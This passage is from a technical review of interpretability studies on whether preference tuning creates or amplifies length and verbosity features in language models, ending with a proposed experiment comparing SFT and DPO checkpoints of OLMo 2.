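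In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) used a preference objective to train a small adapter that changes how active the features in a sparse dictionary are. The adapter relied much more on features for style and formatting than on features for concepts such as honesty. This supports the view that a model can satisfy preference data largely by adjusting existing features, including ones that could make answers longer. But the adapter couldn't add features to the dictionary, so the experiment can't show whether ordinary preference tuning would create new ones.

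### Four components in Llama 3.2 1B

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, also concludes that preference tuning has a low-rank effect. Chaudhury ran the Llama 3.2 1B base model and its Instruct version on 80 preference pairs, then replaced the base model's activations at one layer with the Instruct model's and measured how much this raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Replacing activations in the middle layers had the largest effect. At layer 9, a reconstruction of the Instruct activations from four components had nearly the same effect (161.6) as the full activations (160.3).

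The four components came from an SVD of the Instruct model's activations, not of the difference between the models. They are therefore the directions that account for most of the Instruct model's activity on this text, and the base model may use much the same ones. Tuning could have created, amplified or left unchanged any of them. Chaudhury could check how much they overlap with the base model's leading components, or decompose the difference instead.

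The effect is also surprisingly large. The gain of 160 in relative log-probability is far more than the 10 in the earlier DPO example, and part of it may come from the patch disrupting the model's predictions. A patch that makes every token less likely penalises longer answers more. If each token's log-probability fell by 5, an answer with 32 extra tokens would lose an extra 160. The patch would then appear to favour the preferred answers if they were shorter. Chaudhury included controls with random activations, but scoring the answers per token would test this more directly.

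Several details make the result harder to interpret. Chaudhury describes the Instruct model as the product of supervised tuning, but a figure caption labels the same comparison DPO. Chaudhury also writes that the four components contain about 15% of the variance, but the accompanying table gives a variance ratio of 0.986. A regression meant to confirm the importance of layer 8 gives it a negative coefficient, so larger changes at that layer were associated with smaller gains.

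### Measuring how much tuning had to teach

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, approach the difference between old and new through the amount of information a model absorbs in training. If fine-tuning only brings out an ability the model already has, a few examples may be enough. Teaching a new ability should take more information. They measure this with the excess description length (EDL):

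$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};\, x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\, L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

The first term adds up the model's loss on each of the $n$ training examples just before it trains on that example. The second is the finished model's average loss on new examples, multiplied by $n$. The difference measures how much worse the model predicted during training than it does at the end.

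The DPO loss can be used in this formula because it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model implicitly gives to the recorded preference. Suppose training on 1,000 pairs reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.40. If the loss falls steadily over the first 20 pairs and then stays level, the EDL is about 20 × 0.145 = 2.9, or about 4 bits after dividing by the natural logarithm of 2. If it falls steadily over all 1,000, the EDL is about 145, or 209 bits. Both runs end at the same loss, but the second model had to learn much more from the data.

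EDL could give a rough idea of whether a preference for long answers is easy for a base model to acquire. One could tune copies of the model on the same answers, with one set of labels favouring the longer answer and another following an arbitrary rule, such as which answer has more words with an even number of letters. The training settings would have to match, because a lower learning rate slows the fall in the loss and can raise the EDL even if the final models are equally good. Teaching the model the chat format beforehand would also help, because Donoway and colleagues show that learning a format can cause an early drop in loss that has little to do with learning the ability itself.

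A low EDL would still not show that the model had reused a length direction from pretraining. Donoway and colleagues specify that EDL measures predictive information, not what the model represents internally. A simple new feature might take only a few bits to learn, and so might a uniform drop in the chance of stopping, which needs no length feature.

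## Which training stage is responsible, and what comparison would decide the question

Most studies of model internals so far compare a base model with a finished chat model. The chat model has had instruction tuning as well as preference tuning, and often further reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show which stage produced a difference. The results on the length latents in Gemma and the four components in Llama 3.2 1B both have this problem.

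Suppose a length latent has an activation of 6 in a chat model and 0 in its base model on the same text. At least three training histories could explain this difference.

| What happened | Base | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT created the feature and DPO left it alone | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| SFT created it and DPO doubled it | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| DPO created it | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Preference tuning created the feature only in the last row. In the middle row, supervised fine-tuning created the feature and preference tuning amplified it. This case fits neither "created by preference tuning" nor "already in the pretrained model", but it is quite plausible, because supervised examples show a model how long an assistant's answers are before preference tuning begins.

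### Answer lengths by stage

Supervised tuning can change answer length a great deal without any preference data. *TUDUM* (2026) describes a project to make Qwen3.5-27B reason in Turkish. After supervised tuning alone, the model's average answer fell from 1,752 words to 330 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and from 1,266 to 404 on a Turkish multiple-choice test. The example answers came from a teacher model with a limit on its output, and the tuned model probably learned to match their length as well as their language. In Tsymboi and colleagues' pipeline, supervised tuning made answers longer instead.

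DPO often makes answers longer still. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that DPO lengthened the Tülu 2 models' answers to an average of 283 words at 7 billion parameters, 277 at 13 billion and 267 at 70 billion.

Many pipelines then end with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, known as RLVR. Its effect on length depends on the starting model. In *DeReason* (2026), a base model's answers were about 1,200 tokens long at every score level when training began. Within 40 steps, the highest-scoring answers were over 1,000 tokens longer than the lowest-scoring ones. When training started from an instruction-tuned model, it mostly shortened answers of all kinds.

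RLVR can also directly train a model to end its answers. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) re-ran the tuning of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, with Ai2's own scripts. In the RLVR stage, an answer that doesn't finish with the end-of-text token earns no reward, even if it is correct. Comparing the finished OLMo 2 model with its base therefore mixes the effect of this rule with the effects of DPO.

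### Other traits, followed through the stages

For traits other than length, several studies have compared the checkpoints that developers released after each training stage. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether models can tell human-written German texts from AI-written ones. The score, $d'$, is 0 at chance and negative if the model ranks the texts the wrong way round. On textbook summaries, OLMo 2 7B scored −0.12 as a base model, −0.50 after SFT, −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 in the final model. Apertus 1.5 fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at SFT and then stayed near zero.

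Linear probes separated the texts well in every model, so the main change was in how the models used that information to answer, which is closer to a changed read-out than to a new feature. But SFT was not always responsible. On short chat messages, the score for OLMo 3 Instruct fell from −0.09 after SFT to −0.30 after DPO.

Laubrock also showed that such a change needs little supervised data. Adding about 2,000 labelled authorship judgements to 20,000 ordinary conversations moved the answers in the direction the labels implied, while probe results on the text itself changed little. Every conversation in an instruction-tuning set also shows the model when to stop, so SFT has far more examples that could change how a model uses a length signal.

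*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found a similar pattern in a test of how well OLMo 2 7B recalls information from its prompt. Failures fell from 194 of 400 to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after SFT, then levelled off. The paper cautions that these results don't establish which stage formed the representation.

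Which stage has the largest effect can also depend on model size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how many plausible continuations OLMo 2 has while writing a story. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced this number by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked habits that the Tülu 3 models had learned from their supervised data. The habits generally survived DPO and RLVR. Some grew stronger and others weaker, and the researchers found no rule that predicted which. If verbosity behaves the same way, the middle row of the table is correct.

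The finding that SFT is responsible for most of the change may not extend to length, because preference data often favour longer answers but rarely concern authorship or recall.

### What supervised tuning changes inside a model

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with versions that had received only SFT, using OLMo 2 at four sizes and Mistral 7B. The middle layers changed little and the last layers changed most. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, a measure of how similarly the base and SFT models arrange the same inputs stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the final layer. The weights also changed more in the upper layers.

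This doesn't rule out new length features in the middle layers, where Minder and colleagues found theirs. Tuning could add a perpendicular component a fifth as long as the original activation, and the cosine between the old and new activations would still be 0.98. The layers that change most also aren't necessarily the ones that matter for a given behaviour. When Laubrock combined the early layers of one checkpoint with the later layers of another, the change in authorship judgements came from the early layers.

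*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) shows that such similarity scores can miss large changes in latent activations. After supervised training on 2,000 logical inference examples, the activations of Gemma 3 1B at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with their original values. When the same comparison was made using the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, the cosine similarity was only 0.557. Because the autoencoder's dictionary was fixed, this result shows that training changed which existing latents were active, but it can't show whether training created new ones. Chopra calls the starting model a base model, but it is Google's instruction-tuned release, so the experiment measures the effect of further tuning.

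### Comparisons that start after instruction tuning

Comparing an instruction-tuned model with its DPO version removes the confound. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, using Llama 3.1 8B tuned on the public OLMo 3 data. After SFT, they trained a sparse autoencoder and measured which groups of latents were more active on preferred answers than on rejected ones. These differences predicted well which groups would become more active in the model's answers after DPO ($R^2$ = 0.9).

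Latents available before DPO describe much of what DPO changed, as one would expect if DPO mainly adjusts existing features. But a dictionary of those latents would miss any feature that DPO created. Bhalla and colleagues compared answers that each model wrote itself, so a latent for headings could become more active just because the DPO model wrote more headings.

Their method also cancels out a general preference for length, which is much of what matters here. Longer answers activate more latents of every kind, so they correct for this by comparing each group of examples with the rest of the dataset. That correction is sensible for finding specific habits, but it removes the general preference along with the unwanted effect.

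They also give a theoretical reason to expect preference tuning to build on the starting model. Under a reward $r$ and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before preference tuning. Each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero.

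Suppose the reward is 0.00025 per token, $\beta$ is 0.1, and $\pi_0$ has a 1 in 200 chance of stopping at each token. At the optimum, each extra token multiplies an answer's relative probability by $e^{0.0025}$, and the average length rises from 200 tokens to about 400. Doubling the reward to 0.0005 would raise the average to nearly 80,000. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but a slight preference for length could still make a model's answers much longer than those in its data.

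The formula describes only outputs, however, so it doesn't favour an old direction over a new one.

In an appendix, Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and on Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, which Nvidia made from it by extended reinforcement learning. The BatchTopK crosscoder found no latents exclusive to the later model. The L1 crosscoder found 59, but 58 of them failed the latent scaling check. Even with a loose limit of 0.6 on both scaling ratios and no relative-norm criterion, the BatchTopK crosscoder had only 22 latents that favoured the later model, compared with 2,035 for Gemma's base and chat pair.

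The evidence that SFT creates features and later stages adjust them is only suggestive. Nemotron's training emphasised reasoning rather than human preferences between answers, and its starting model had already learned to write long chains of thought. Both models are small, and Minder and colleagues generally examined only the middle layer.

A count of zero may also be due to the method. Minder and colleagues got the same result when they compared Gemma's chat model with Meditron, a version adapted to medicine. The BatchTopK crosscoder found no exclusive latents, and the L1 crosscoder found 246, of which 235 were false. These two different kinds of training would both give zero if the crosscoder misses modest changes, as it did in at least half of the models that Kassem and colleagues tested.

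### Models with published checkpoints

A proper test requires a checkpoint from every training stage, but most developers release only the base model and the finished chat model. A few developers of open models also release the intermediate checkpoints.

| Family | Checkpoints | Complication for a study of length |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | Base, SFT, DPO, final | The DPO loss averages over tokens, at least at 1 billion parameters |
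| Tülu 3, built on Llama 3.1 | SFT, DPO, final | The DPO loss averages over tokens |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | Base, SFT, DPO, final | SFT starts from a reasoning model, and developers controlled length |
| Apertus 1.5 | Base, SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, final | Reinforcement learning comes before DPO |

The way Ai2 built OLMo 3 complicates the comparison. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) identifies the reasoning model in the table as the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3's Think line. According to *Olmo 3*, Ai2 also tried several length limits on the preference data and chose among the resulting models partly by comparing performance with response length. The released model's response length therefore reflects this selection as well as its training.

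OLMo 2 has the simplest sequence of stages, but its released DPO checkpoint is not ideal either. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), which re-ran SFT and DPO for the 1-billion-parameter version, describes the loss as length-normalised. Length normalisation removes the extra weight that ordinary DPO gives to long answers, so the experiment needs at least one new run with the ordinary loss. Such a run seems practical, since the paper repeated the training with different random seeds using public data (866,138 supervised examples and 378,301 preference pairs).

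### The decisive experiment

Researchers could start from the OLMo 2 base model and its SFT checkpoint, then make two preference-tuned models from that same SFT checkpoint and the same preference pairs. One would use ordinary DPO. The other would use the length-regularised loss from Park and colleagues, which for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\,|y_w| - \alpha\,|y_l|\right)$$

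where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the answers have 400 and 200 tokens. If the long answer is the preferred one, the added terms come to 2, and the loss at the start of training is already down to 0.13 from 0.69. The model has little left to learn from that pair. If the short answer is the preferred one, the loss starts at 2.13, and the pair initially pulls on the model about seven times as hard.

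In Park and colleagues' experiments, the regularised models' answers were only slightly longer than the SFT model's. Some of these models matched the average answer length of ordinary DPO runs with a much larger $\beta$, yet had a higher KL divergence from their starting point. A good control should combine a large change in the model with little change in answer length, as these models do.

The control is imperfect because the regularised loss reweights whole pairs. If long preferred answers also tend to have headings, the regularised model will also learn less about headings. Liu and colleagues' length-desensitised DPO, which reduces the weight of only the longer answer's extra tokens, could serve as another control. A second ordinary DPO run with a different seed would show how much two models differ by chance.

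Narrow training can leave traces in a model's activations, which is a good reason not to train a model only to write long answers, even though that would make the effect easier to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models, each trained on one narrow subject, such as false facts about baking. The average difference in activations between the tuned and original models revealed the subject even on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. Adding this difference during generation produced text like the training data.

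Ordinary chat tuning left few or no such traces. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues suspect that narrow training causes overfitting, because a model can lower its loss by always representing the subject its training documents share. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably.

A model trained on thousands of pairs in which the longer answer is always preferred could also develop a large, constant shift for length that ordinary preference tuning would never produce. The length version in *Mechanistic Origins of Specification Gaming*, which a probe could identify perfectly, may be an example. If researchers need a stronger effect, they could build a preference for length into a small share of otherwise ordinary data. Bhalla and colleagues did something similar when they planted other traits in 5% of their prompts.

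Before looking for any direction, researchers could exchange activations between the SFT and DPO models, as Laubrock did for authorship. The DPO model would answer a question with its activations on the prompt replaced by the SFT model's. If the answers shrink to the length of the SFT model's, DPO lengthened them mainly by changing how the model processes the request. If they stay long, the change acts while the model writes, and a crosscoder analysis should focus on tokens within the answer.

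Researchers would next find length and verbosity directions in the base model by putting example answers of varied length in the prompt. They would then compare each pair of models using a crosscoder, probe transfer and the weight comparison. These steps only suggest candidates, so researchers would finish by removing each candidate from the DPO model and counting the tokens in the model's answers.

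Setting the direction to zero would remove whatever the SFT model used it for as well. It is better to restore the SFT model's value, with a formula that Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues use to test their own differences. For a direction $d$,

$$\tilde{h} = P\,h^{\text{SFT}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{DPO}}, \qquad P = \frac{d\,d^\top}{\lVert d \rVert^2}$$

Both models process the same text as the DPO model generates it. The formula restores the SFT model's activation along $d$ in the DPO model and leaves everything else unchanged. If the SFT model's answers average 250 tokens, the DPO model's 400, and the restored model's 280, the direction accounts for 120 of the 150 added tokens, or 80%. Restoring unrelated directions gives a baseline. Later layers may barely respond to random vectors, so Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues use differences between pairs of real activations instead.

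### What each position predicts

The table compares the SFT model with the ordinary DPO model. "Old direction" means the base model's length or verbosity direction.

| Measurement | Amplification | New feature | No dedicated feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation along the old direction, same text | Rises, and rises less under length-regularised DPO | About the same | About the same, or a small rise |
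| Crosscoder | A shared length latent has a longer output vector in the DPO model | A length latent is exclusive to the DPO model and passes latent scaling | Latents for headings, caveats or examples change separately |
| Probe transfer from the base model | Works, and predicts longer answers | Works for the old signal but misses the added length | Works, with little change in its predictions |
| Weight difference | Aligns with the old direction | Aligns with a direction the base model didn't use for length | Spreads over many habits, or lowers the end token's score everywhere |
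| Restoring the old direction to its SFT value | Removes most of the added length | Removes little; restoring the new direction removes most | Removes little, and so does restoring any other single feature |

The amplification column describes the simplest case. Tuning could also change which prompts activate the feature. The activation would then rise only on some prompts, and the feature could appear in the crosscoder as a latent exclusive to the tuned model. If tuning instead made later layers respond more strongly to the same activation, restoring the activation to its pretrained level would not remove the added verbosity. Researchers would have to steer both models and compare the effects, or restore the pretrained weights that read the feature's direction.

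The weight comparison is the least reliable, because changes in earlier layers can make a direction more active. The last row should count most, since only restoration tests what causes the added length. The restoration result may well be mixed. For example, if the old direction accounts for half of the added tokens and a new one for a third, both positions are partly right.

Running the same measurements on the base and SFT models would settle which stage was responsible. If the feature that DPO strengthened is absent from the base model and present after SFT, then SFT created it. The search of the base model should include long assistant-style answers, in case the feature exists there but is rarely active on other text.

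The analysis takes little compute for small models. For models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, Minder and colleagues estimate 8 hours on one H100 to collect a model's activations and 10 hours on an A100 to train a crosscoder. Five models and four crosscoders would therefore take about 80 hours, not counting the tuning runs. The analysis would then need to be repeated in larger models, because the balance between SFT and DPO in *Beyond Surface Alignment* reversed between 7 and 13 billion parameters.
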